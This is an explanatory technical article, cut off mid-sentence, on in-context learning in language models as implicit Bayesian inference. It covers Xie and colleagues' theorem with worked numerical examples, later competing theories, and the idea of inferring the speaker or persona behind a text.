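# In-context learning as Bayesian inference about who is speaking

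## Language models, prompts and hidden causes of text

The Bayesian account of in-context learning is a theory of how large language models pick up a task, style or character from their prompts. According to the theory, the best continuation of a text depends on unseen facts about where the text came from, and a model uses its prompt as evidence about those facts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the theory its mathematical form. In that paper, the hidden fact is a property of the whole document, such as its topic or format. The hidden fact could also be the speaker, meaning the real person or fictional character whose words the text presents. In that case, the theory says that a model infers from its prompt who is speaking and continues in that voice.

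### Base models and chat models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the tokens in real documents get higher probabilities. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the quantity that training drives down as a sum over the positions in a text:

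$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, a token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand.

This first and longest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper.

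A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users in dialogue. This further training, called post-training, includes fine-tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more probable. The model receives a transcript with labelled turns and writes the turns of one character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that produces its lines. A prompt can also produce such a character without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request and let a language model continue the transcript.

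The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes the proportions easiest to see there. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" aimed at code, mathematics and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training followed, with fine-tuning on example responses, tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. But the midtraining data already included instructions and written-out reasoning, added deliberately to prepare for post-training. A modern corpus may also contain text written by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists such synthetic data among the training material. A recent base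 model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training, which makes any comparison between base and chat models harder to interpret.

### Learning from a prompt

Xie and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, the last line could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". The first two lines make a nationality much more likely, though nobody had trained GPT-3 on this exercise and its weights didn't change as it processed the prompt.

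In-context learning is any change in a model's predictions that comes from the text in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which happens during training, and points out that worked examples are only one form of it. An instruction or a few paragraphs in a distinctive voice can also change the predictions.

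Xie and colleagues trace the behaviour to pretraining. Wikipedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts them well must infer the kind of document from its first sentences. They call this unobserved property a latent concept. A lay account from the Stanford AI Lab describes a concept as a set of document-level statistics covering which words are common, how the text is laid out and how its parts relate. The nationality prompt is an odd document, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed under stated assumptions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

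### Mixtures and Bayes' rule

The assumption underneath all this is that the training text comes from a mixture. To generate a document from a mixture, first draw a hidden source $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$, then draw the text from that source. The reader sees only the text, whose overall probability is the average over sources:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{text} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

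The probability $p(\theta)$ of a source before anyone has read the text is its prior. The likelihood $p(\text{text} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the text under that source, and the posterior $p(\theta \mid \text{text})$ is the probability of the source once the text is taken into account. Bayes' rule connects them. For two rival sources A and B it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{text})}{p(B \mid \text{text})} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{p(\text{text} \mid A)}{p(\text{text} \mid B)}$$

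Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under A than under B.

In an invented archive, one document in ten is about football and the rest are about finance, so the prior odds on football are 1 to 9. The first sentence of a document contains the word "club", which appears in 12% of football sentences and 2% of finance sentences. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of football. The second sentence contains "shares", which appears in 1% of football sentences and 4% of finance sentences. The ratio is a quarter, so the probability of football drops to 14%. The third contains "goalkeeper", which appears in 3% of football sentences and 0.1% of finance sentences. The ratio is 30, which raises the odds to 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of football.

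Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The document's log odds start at −3.17 bits. The three words add 2.58, −2 and 4.91, which brings the total to 2.32, the base-2 logarithm of 5. Each piece of evidence adds a positive or negative weight. The weights can be added this way only if the sentences are independent once the topic is fixed. In real text, each likelihood ratio has to take the earlier words into account, because the second "club" in a paragraph gives less evidence about the topic than the first.

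A reader can forecast the next sentence without deciding on a topic by using the posterior predictive, which is the average of every source's forecast, weighted by the source's posterior probability. Before the document began, the chance of "club" in a given sentence was 3%. After the three sentences, it is five sixths of 12% plus one sixth of 2%, or about 10%. The probabilities of the topics changed, but the word frequencies for each topic did not. On the Bayesian account, this is how a prompt can change a model's predictions without changing its weights.

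The next-token training objective gives a reason to expect Bayesian inference from language models in particular. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof that the posterior predictive is the optimum of next-token training on a mixture of sources. For any fixed context, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities of what comes next. In a mixture, those true probabilities are the average of the sources' next-token probabilities, weighted by how probable each source is given the context. The best possible predictor is therefore the Bayesian one, whatever the network's design. The proof does not show that a given network can represent this predictor or that training will find it.

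A good enough predictor must therefore look Bayesian on text like its training data. Better tests of the theory are prompts unlike anything in the corpus, and models that developers have since trained toward a goal other than predicting a corpus.

### Hidden states and average evidence

Xie and colleagues built each source in their mixture as a hidden Markov model, which generates a sequence by moving between states that the reader cannot see. The current state determines the probabilities of the token that appears and of the state that follows. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1. The odds are 2 to 1 that it is the fixed 1 rather than the random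 digit, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. If the next digit is also 1, the first must have been the fixed 1, because the random digit is always followed by a 0.

The observer in this example knows the rules of the process and must infer only the current state. A reader of a document from Xie and colleagues' mixture must infer both the state, which changes from token to token, and the concept, which sets the rules and stays the same throughout the document.

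How fast the evidence builds up depends on how different the sources are. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when P is the true source and Q the rival. It is zero if the two assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a reader of the archive checks only whether each sentence contains "club". If the document is about football, the average gain for football is just 0.17 bits per sentence, because many sentences lack the word and each of them is slight evidence against football. Starting from −3.17 bits, the reader needs about eighteen sentences, on average, to reach even odds. If the document is about finance, the average gain for finance is only 0.10 bits per sentence, so the measure is not symmetric. It takes a long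 text to tell similar sources apart, which will matter when the sources are speakers who talk much alike.

### Behaving like a Bayesian and computing like one

Does a language model continue a text as if it had inferred who wrote it? Does that description still hold after the training that turns a base model into a chat model? Both questions can be about the model's outputs or about its mechanism. The claim about outputs is that the model's probabilities match those of a Bayesian reasoner with some prior over speakers. The claim about mechanism is stronger. It says that the network computes these probabilities by representing the possible speakers, weighting them by the evidence and averaging their predictions. A table that listed the right probabilities for every prompt would satisfy only the first claim.

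In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution, and can be informative about a system that only roughly approximates that solution. They cite tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, probably because 30 appears much more often in text. A strong prior would produce this kind of error.

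Outputs alone can be evidence against the first claim. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which holds for any Bayesian forecaster of data whose order does not matter. If the forecaster invents further data from its own predictions and then conditions on them, its forecast must stay the same on average, because the invented data add no information. Falck and colleagues found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic tasks, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a related test in which a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered ordinary multiple-choice questions, each one repeatedly. Its average answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Stable averages are necessary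 but not sufficient for the martingale property.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models more directly by giving them hypotheses, priors and experimental results and asking for a posterior. Across model families and release years, the answers diverged substantially from the correct ones after only a few experiments. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a chat model for statistical inference. It bears less on the theory here, which concerns the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, not the probabilities it states when asked.

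Evidence for the second claim has to come from inside the network. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) split this claim into four increasingly strict requirements: the model acts Bayesian, represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, acts because of those beliefs, and turns them into choices as the theory prescribes. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences. They compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices.

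The first copy agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with a third by chance. Simple linear readouts recovered approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the first. The copies did less well on the stricter requirements. Altering the internal beliefs shifted the first copy's recommendations, but no single layer or token position carried the effect. The second copy held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that how well they could decode a model's beliefs did not predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian ones. Decoding a belief from a network therefore does not prove that the output depends on it, even in a model trained on the answers of a perfect Bayesian.

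## The theorem: inferring a hidden document concept from a prompt

The theorem of Xie and colleagues is only about a predictor's outputs. It assumes a predictor that models its training mixture perfectly. Under certain conditions, this predictor will infer the right concept from a prompt of worked examples, even though no training document looks like that prompt. Other researchers have since studied how a network might carry out the calculation.

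### Generating documents and prompts

To generate a document, we first draw a concept $\theta$ from a family $\Theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which are the chances of moving from one hidden state to another. The chain runs for $T$ steps and emits one token at each. In a toy version, the hidden states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The biography concept makes the sequence name, nationality, occupation likely. A cast-list concept could use the same states but go straight from name to occupation. The corpus is then a mixture with one source for each concept.

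Prompts come from a different process, in which all the examples share one concept $\theta^*$, the prompt concept. Each example starts from a new hidden state drawn from a separate distribution $p_{\text{prompt}}$, and the chain then runs under $\theta^*$ until it has emitted $k$ tokens. The first $k-1$ tokens are the input ("Albert Einstein was") and the last is the output ("German"). A delimiter such as a line break follows each example. The full prompt consists of $n$ examples with their delimiters, together written $S_n$, followed by a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ without its output. The task is to predict the missing token $y$.

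Each example in the prompt starts afresh, which creates odd jumps such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If a jump from a nationality to a new name has probability 0.001 under the biography concept, five jumps multiply the probability of the prompt under that concept by $10^{-15}$.

If the jump is equally improbable under every concept, its probability cancels out of the odds and doesn't affect the inference. But if a rival concept makes the jump more probable, each new example shifts the odds toward that rival. With a probability of 0.002 under the rival and 0.001 under the true concept, each new example doubles the odds on the rival, and the text inside the examples has to supply enough evidence to outweigh this.

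The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is a standard result in statistics. Under regularity conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the value of the hidden variable that makes the data most probable. But the theorem typically assumes independent observations from the same distribution as the model, and prompts violate both assumptions. Under the pretraining distribution, the examples in a document depend on each other, because the hidden state before a delimiter affects the state after it. The prompt also comes from a process that pretraining never used. Gunst and Shcherbakova extended the theorem to hidden Markov models in 2008, but not to observations from a different distribution, so Xie and colleagues needed a new proof.

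### The five assumptions

The proof uses five assumptions.

1. Only certain hidden states produce the delimiter. A set $\mathcal{D}$ of delimiter states always emits it, and no other state ever does: $p(o^{\text{delim}} \mid h, \theta) = 1$ for $h$ in $\mathcal{D}$, and 0 otherwise.
2. The delimiter is not much more typical of a rival concept than of the true one. From any state $h$, the probability of moving to a given delimiter state is above $c_1$ under $\theta^*$ and below $c_2$ under every other concept. The probability that a document begins in that state lies between $c_3$ and $c_4$.
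3. Examples begin roughly where text after a delimiter would begin. The measure is total variation (TV) distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For every delimiter state, $TV(p_{\text{prompt}}(h),\, p(h \mid h^{\text{delim}}, \theta^*)) < \Delta/4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the best answer to the test input and the runner-up.
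4. The family of concepts is well-specified, meaning that it includes the true one: $\theta^* \in \Theta$.
5. The true concept rules nothing out. Under $\theta^*$, every transition has probability above $c_5 > 0$, every state has probability at least $c_8 > 0$ of beginning a document, and for every token there is a state that emits it with probability above $c_6 > 0$. The prior covers the whole family and has an upper bound.

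Without the last assumption, a single impossible transition could give the whole prompt probability zero under the true concept, and no later evidence could raise it.

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, point out that applying the theorem to tasks like the nationality prompt requires a further assumption. The hidden chain can move from one person to another within biographies, but never from biographies to tweets or articles about cities. This amounts to assuming that similar texts about different people tend to appear next to each other in the corpus.

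### From the integral to a single concept

The predictor's probability for an answer $y$ is the posterior predictive, written with an integral because the concepts may vary continuously:

$$p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) = \int p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}})\, d\theta$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the prompt times the prior. Dividing everything by the likelihood of the prompt under $\theta^*$ does not change the ranking of answers, because that number is the same for every $y$. The result is

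$$p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) \propto \int p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}, \theta)\, \exp(n\, r_n(\theta))\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example in favour of $\theta$ over $\theta^*$. For the true concept, $r_n(\theta^*) = 0$, so $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta^*))$ equals 1 however long the prompt is. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number for another concept $\theta$, then $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$ shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. At $r_n(\theta) = -0.5$, it is 0.0067 after ten examples and 0.000045 after twenty. If this holds for every other concept, only the true concept contributes to the integral in the limit.

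It remains to show that $r_n$ has a negative limit. The chain rule of probability writes the likelihood of the prompt as a product with one factor per example, each of which depends on the examples before it. This dependence has to pass through the delimiter. Seeing a delimiter reveals that the chain is in one of the states in $\mathcal{D}$, though not which one, and the bounds $c_1$ to $c_4$ limit how much that uncertainty can matter. The likelihood therefore equals the product of the separate probabilities $p(O_i \mid \theta)$, where $O_i$ is the $i$-th example, up to a constant factor per example. As $n$ grows, the average over examples approaches its expected value:

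$$\lim_{n \to \infty} r_n(\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{O \sim p_{\text{prompt}}}\left[\log \frac{p(O \mid \theta)}{p(O \mid \theta^*)}\right] + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The expected value equals the KL divergence of the examples from the true concept minus their divergence from the rival. The divergence from the true concept is at most $\log(1/c_8)$, because the examples follow $\theta^*$ in everything but their starting states. The divergence from the rival splits into a sum over the tokens of an example. So

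$$\lim_{n \to \infty} r_n(\theta) < -\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) + \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

where $KL_j$ is the average evidence against the rival from the $j$-th token, given the earlier tokens of the same example, and

$$\epsilon_{\text{start}} = \log \frac{1}{c_8}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{delim}} = 2 \log \frac{c_2}{c_1} + \log \frac{c_4}{c_3}$$

### The distinguishability condition

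The limit is negative if the evidence inside an example exceeds the two error terms. Xie and colleagues call this distinguishability:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} \quad \text{for every } \theta \neq \theta^*$$

Suppose, with invented constants, that $c_1 = 0.1$, $c_2 = 0.2$, $c_3 = 0.1$, $c_4 = 0.2$ and $c_8 = 0.05$. Natural logarithms measure evidence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The delimiter term is $3 \log 2$, or 2.08 nats, and the start term is $\log 20$, or 3.00 nats, so each example must provide more than 5.08 nats of evidence against every rival. If each token provides an average of 0.8 nats against the closest rival, examples need at least seven tokens, because six give only 4.8 nats and seven give 5.6.

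At seven tokens the margin is only about half a nat per example. At ten tokens it is 2.9 nats, so in the long run each new example divides the odds on the rival by at least about 18. Longer examples help because the errors occur once per example, while the evidence grows with every token.

The error terms are worst-case bounds, so a prompt with six-token examples may work well even though the theorem doesn't cover it. The terms also grow with the complexity of the text. The starting probabilities of all the hidden states add to 1, so $c_8$ can be at most one divided by the number of states, and a value of 0.05 allows at most twenty states. With ten thousand states, the start term would be at least 9.2 nats, and examples would need fifteen tokens if the other constants stayed the same.

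### Theorem 1

If the five assumptions and distinguishability hold, then as the number of examples grows,

$$\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) \;\to\; \arg\max_y\, p_{\text{prompt}}(y \mid x_{\text{test}})$$

The most likely answer under the pretraining distribution, given the prompt, becomes the most likely answer under the process that generated the prompt. The error rate falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve, which may not be zero because the true answer is random.

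Identifying the right concept isn't quite enough to prove this, because the predictor treats the test input as if it began the way text usually does after a delimiter, and the prompt process may begin it differently. The third assumption limits this mismatch. Suppose the right probabilities are 60% for "Polish" and 30% for "French", so that $\Delta$ is 0.3. The mismatch in starting states can then be at most 0.075, and Xie and colleagues show that each answer's probability shifts by less than 0.15. "Polish" therefore remains the most likely answer, though its predicted probability may be wrong.

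According to the theorem, both the inputs of the examples and their pairing with outputs are evidence about the hidden concept. Xie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test in which a model completes short passages. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200 to 300 characters in the prompt, and 70.7% with five examples of 500 to 600 characters, even though the test passages were all short. Repeating the five short examples to reach a similar length gave 69.6%, so length alone did not help. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it.

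### Concepts too close to separate

The proof of Theorem 1 divides by $p(\theta^*)$, so the true concept must have positive prior probability. It can if the concepts form a list, but not if they vary continuously, as the formality of a text might, because a single point on a continuous scale has probability zero. A continuous family also contains concepts arbitrarily close to the true one, and these fail the distinguishability condition however long the examples are.

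Theorems 2 and 3 cover cases where a rival concept fails the condition. The rival's total divergence from the true concept over an example is then no larger than the error terms. The two must therefore make similar predictions, and confusing them should make predictions only slightly worse.

Theorem 2 assumes that predictions change smoothly with the concept. Near $\theta^*$, the divergence is approximately quadratic:

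$$KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta^*)^\top I_j\, (\theta - \theta^*)$$

The matrix $I_j$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the prediction for token $j$ changes as the concept moves in each direction. In the limit of many examples, the error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most

$$g^{-1}\!\left( O\!\left( \frac{\gamma \cdot \sup\,(\epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}})}{k - 1} \right) \right)$$

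Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of these matrices, taken over all token positions, and $g$ is a function that converts a divergence into a difference in error rates. The ratio appears because the evidence comes from all the tokens of an example, while the task depends only on the last token. If a small change in the concept hardly affects the earlier tokens but strongly affects the answer, $\gamma$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

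Theorem 3 removes the smoothness assumption and the factor $\gamma$, but requires the length of the test input to vary at random. The predictor then has to predict tokens at every position after the first, so its average error relates directly to the total divergence. The worked examples still have a fixed length, and Xie and colleagues leave this inconsistency to future work.

Xie and colleagues say the excess error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ because $g^{-1}$ is nearly linear. But for small $\delta$, $g(\delta)$ is close to $\delta^2/2$, so for long examples the bound falls more like $1/\sqrt{k}$. With the invented error terms of 5.08 nats, Theorem 3 allows an excess error of up to 44 percentage points for examples of 51 tokens and 22 points for 201 tokens. For examples shorter than nine tokens, it allows any error rate. These theorems show that longer examples help, but they don't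 predict how accurate a model will be.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that Bayesian inference over documents can pick out the right concept from a prompt that is not a natural document. It gives no independent reason to think that real models are Bayesian, because Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and the proof by Agarwal and colleagues implies that any such model is Bayesian.

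The result also holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples, and there is no bound for judging whether five are enough. It covers only the top-ranked answer, so the probabilities themselves could be wrong. This limits its use for studying speakers, where one wants to know how strongly a model favours one voice over another. The proof does not refer to the network's design.

### Later theories with weaker assumptions

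Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow any mixture of sources, not just hidden Markov models, and let the trained model's probabilities be slightly wrong. They also prove that a finite number of examples is enough, and that this number grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and confidence. To get these results, they assume that passages on either side of a delimiter are nearly independent once the concept is fixed, and that every token has at least some minimum probability in every context.

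Wies and colleagues' separation condition is demanding. If passages are exactly independent and the minimum token probability is $b$, their central lemma requires a divergence of more than $8 \log(1/b)$ between the true concept and any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $b$ is below 1/50,000, so each example must provide more than 86 nats of evidence. At 0.8 nats per token, that takes 109 tokens. The lemma still holds if the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, which fits earlier experiments by Min and colleagues in which random labels barely reduced accuracy. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

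In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replace the hidden Markov model with a causal graph whose three variables are the input, the output and the concept. They state that in-context predictions reach the lowest possible error only if the posterior puts all its weight on the true concept. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the best answer can still rank first when other concepts keep some weight, but it led to a practical method for choosing examples. They trained a few new tokens in a small model to represent a task, then chose the examples that made those tokens most probable. The chosen examples also worked in larger models, and improved average accuracy across eight GPT models and eight text classification datasets.

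A different guarantee comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*. They compare the Bayesian predictor with one that knows the true concept from the start. A mixture gives any sequence of outputs at least $p(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true concept gives it. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss is at most $\log(1/p(\theta^*))$ higher, and over $t$ examples the average extra loss is at most

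$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{1}{p(\theta^*)}$$

With a thousand equally likely concepts, the extra loss after twenty examples is at most 0.35 nats per example. This bound covers the predicted probabilities themselves and applies to short prompts. It doesn't require the concepts to be distinguishable, because confusing two concepts that make the same predictions adds no loss. For a real network, Zhang and colleagues add a term for imperfect pretraining. They multiply this term by the largest ratio, over all prompts, of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in pretraining. That ratio could be enormous for prompts full of unnatural jumps.

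These three theories assume that the prompt's concept is one of those in the mixture. Hahn and Goyal relax this by building documents from a grammar whose operations can combine in new ways, so that the set of possible tasks is open-ended. Their ideal predictor favours the simplest explanation of the prompt. Over prompts with successively more examples, up to $n$, its expected total number of errors is $O(R_n + D)$, where $D$ is the length of the task's description in the grammar and $R_n$ is the extra length needed to describe $n$ repetitions of an operation instead of one. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, because the grammar can describe repetition concisely, the average error goes to zero. A task that appears in no training document can then be learned if it has a short description in terms of familiar operations.

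### Kernel regression and gradient descent

Two other accounts start from what a transformer can compute. The transformer is the network design behind most language models. Its central operation, attention, computes an output at each position as a weighted sum of information from other positions.

In kernel regression, one predicts the output for a new input $x$ by averaging the known outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble $x$:

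$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(x_i, x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j, x)}$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity, and the denominator makes the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that Xie and colleagues do not explain how a practical network could do the inference. Exact inference would need a longer series of matrix multiplications as the prompt grows, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Han, Wang and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of hidden Markov models, the Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression as examples accumulate, apart from an error that depends on how far the task's text differs from the pretraining distribution. A single attention layer could do the averaging. This account therefore mostly complements the Bayesian one by proposing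 how a network might approximate it.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. They averaged the labels in the prompt using the attention weights of individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer. For the best heads, this average matched the model's own answer up to 89% of the time. But kernel regression ignores the order of the examples, which affects the answers of real models. Han and colleagues note that the theory of Xie and colleagues does not account for this effect either.

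The other account compares in-context learning to ordinary training. Gradient descent fits a model to data by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear regression, where the output is $Wx$ for an unknown matrix $W$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on $N$ examples gives the prediction

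$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i^\top x_{\text{test}})$$

This is a sum of the known outputs, weighted by how well each input matches the test input. A simplified attention layer, without the usual normalisation of attention weights, can compute this sum exactly. The network's weights stay fixed, and the "learning" happens in its intermediate values. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems, the layers either arrived at this solution or made very similar predictions. They expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

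The formula is also a kernel average without the denominator, so the two accounts overlap, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines them as "kernel gradient descent". Researchers disagree about the algorithm even for linear regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps.

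None of this contradicts the Bayesian account of outputs. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. The method that matched best depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data, and the widest and deepest networks came close to the Bayesian prediction. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the Bayesian prediction for this problem is the same as that of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A network could compute this prediction with any of several algorithms, without representing a list of hypotheses.

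The regression experiments also differ from language modelling in a way that matters for the theory, because the networks were trained on sequences of inputs and outputs in the same format as the test, so their prompts were not odd documents. Wies and colleagues object that showing that a transformer can implement gradient descent doesn't explain why training on natural text would produce the weights to do it.

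## Treating the speaker as the hidden variable

In the algebra of Xie and colleagues, the hidden concept can be anything that stays the same throughout a document and affects the probabilities of its words. A document's author meets both conditions, so the concept need not be a topic or a format. If each concept is a possible author, the posterior predictive becomes an average over what each author might write next.

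But a hidden Markov model with fixed transition probabilities is a poor description of a person. People write to get something done, and what they write depends on what they believe.

### From beliefs and desires to text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, builds this into the mixture with the belief-desire-intention model, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent has a belief $B$ about the state of the world, for example a probability for each possible state, and desires $D$, which rank possible future states. Together they lead the agent to form an intention $I$. An intention to communicate is an intention to give other people information that will make them act in a way that serves the agent's desires. An utterance $U$ puts the intention into words. Andreas writes the production of a corpus as three random draws:

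$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The corpus contains only the utterances. The overall probability of an utterance is a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

$$p(U) = \sum_{B, D, I} p_{\text{utterance}}(U \mid I)\; p_{\text{intention}}(I \mid B, D)\; p_{\text{agent}}(B, D)$$

This is a mixture whose hidden source is the pair $(B, D)$, and Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of it.

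Suppose a restaurant review begins "The fish was cold". The writer may be a diner who believes the restaurant is bad and wants to warn others, or the owner of the place next door who wants to take its customers. Either could easily write this sentence, so it barely helps a reader tell which one did. If the next sentence is "Try the place next door", the owner becomes more likely. Different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same words, so a reader has to infer the two together.

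Andreas's example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict the next word. But if a program samples the unlikely word "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe. Such authors are rare, so their prior is tiny, but the likelihood ratio in their favour is enormous because almost nobody else would write the sentence. Andreas first tested this kind of inference on a small network trained on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors contradicted each other.

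A text can express beliefs that its author doesn't hold. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect. A good prediction therefore required one set of beliefs for Pat and another for the narrator.

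Andreas calls the three-step process a simplification. Emotions also affect what people write, some text has no communicative purpose, and some comes from automated processes. A program that produces weather reports can still be a source in the mixture, but describing it by its desires makes little sense.

### Personas and what one trait implies about another

How could a model predict an author's views on vaccines if the author has so far written only about taxes? It would have to use correlations between traits in the population of authors. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, represent these correlations with a second level. A persona $\lambda$ generates a group of similar agents, and each agent $\theta$ generates text $x$:

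$$\theta \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid \theta)$$

In their example, the BBC and the *New York Times* belong to the same persona because they write in a similar style and share many beliefs, such as that COVID vaccines are safe. If the text bears on some further trait only through the persona, the prediction for that trait is

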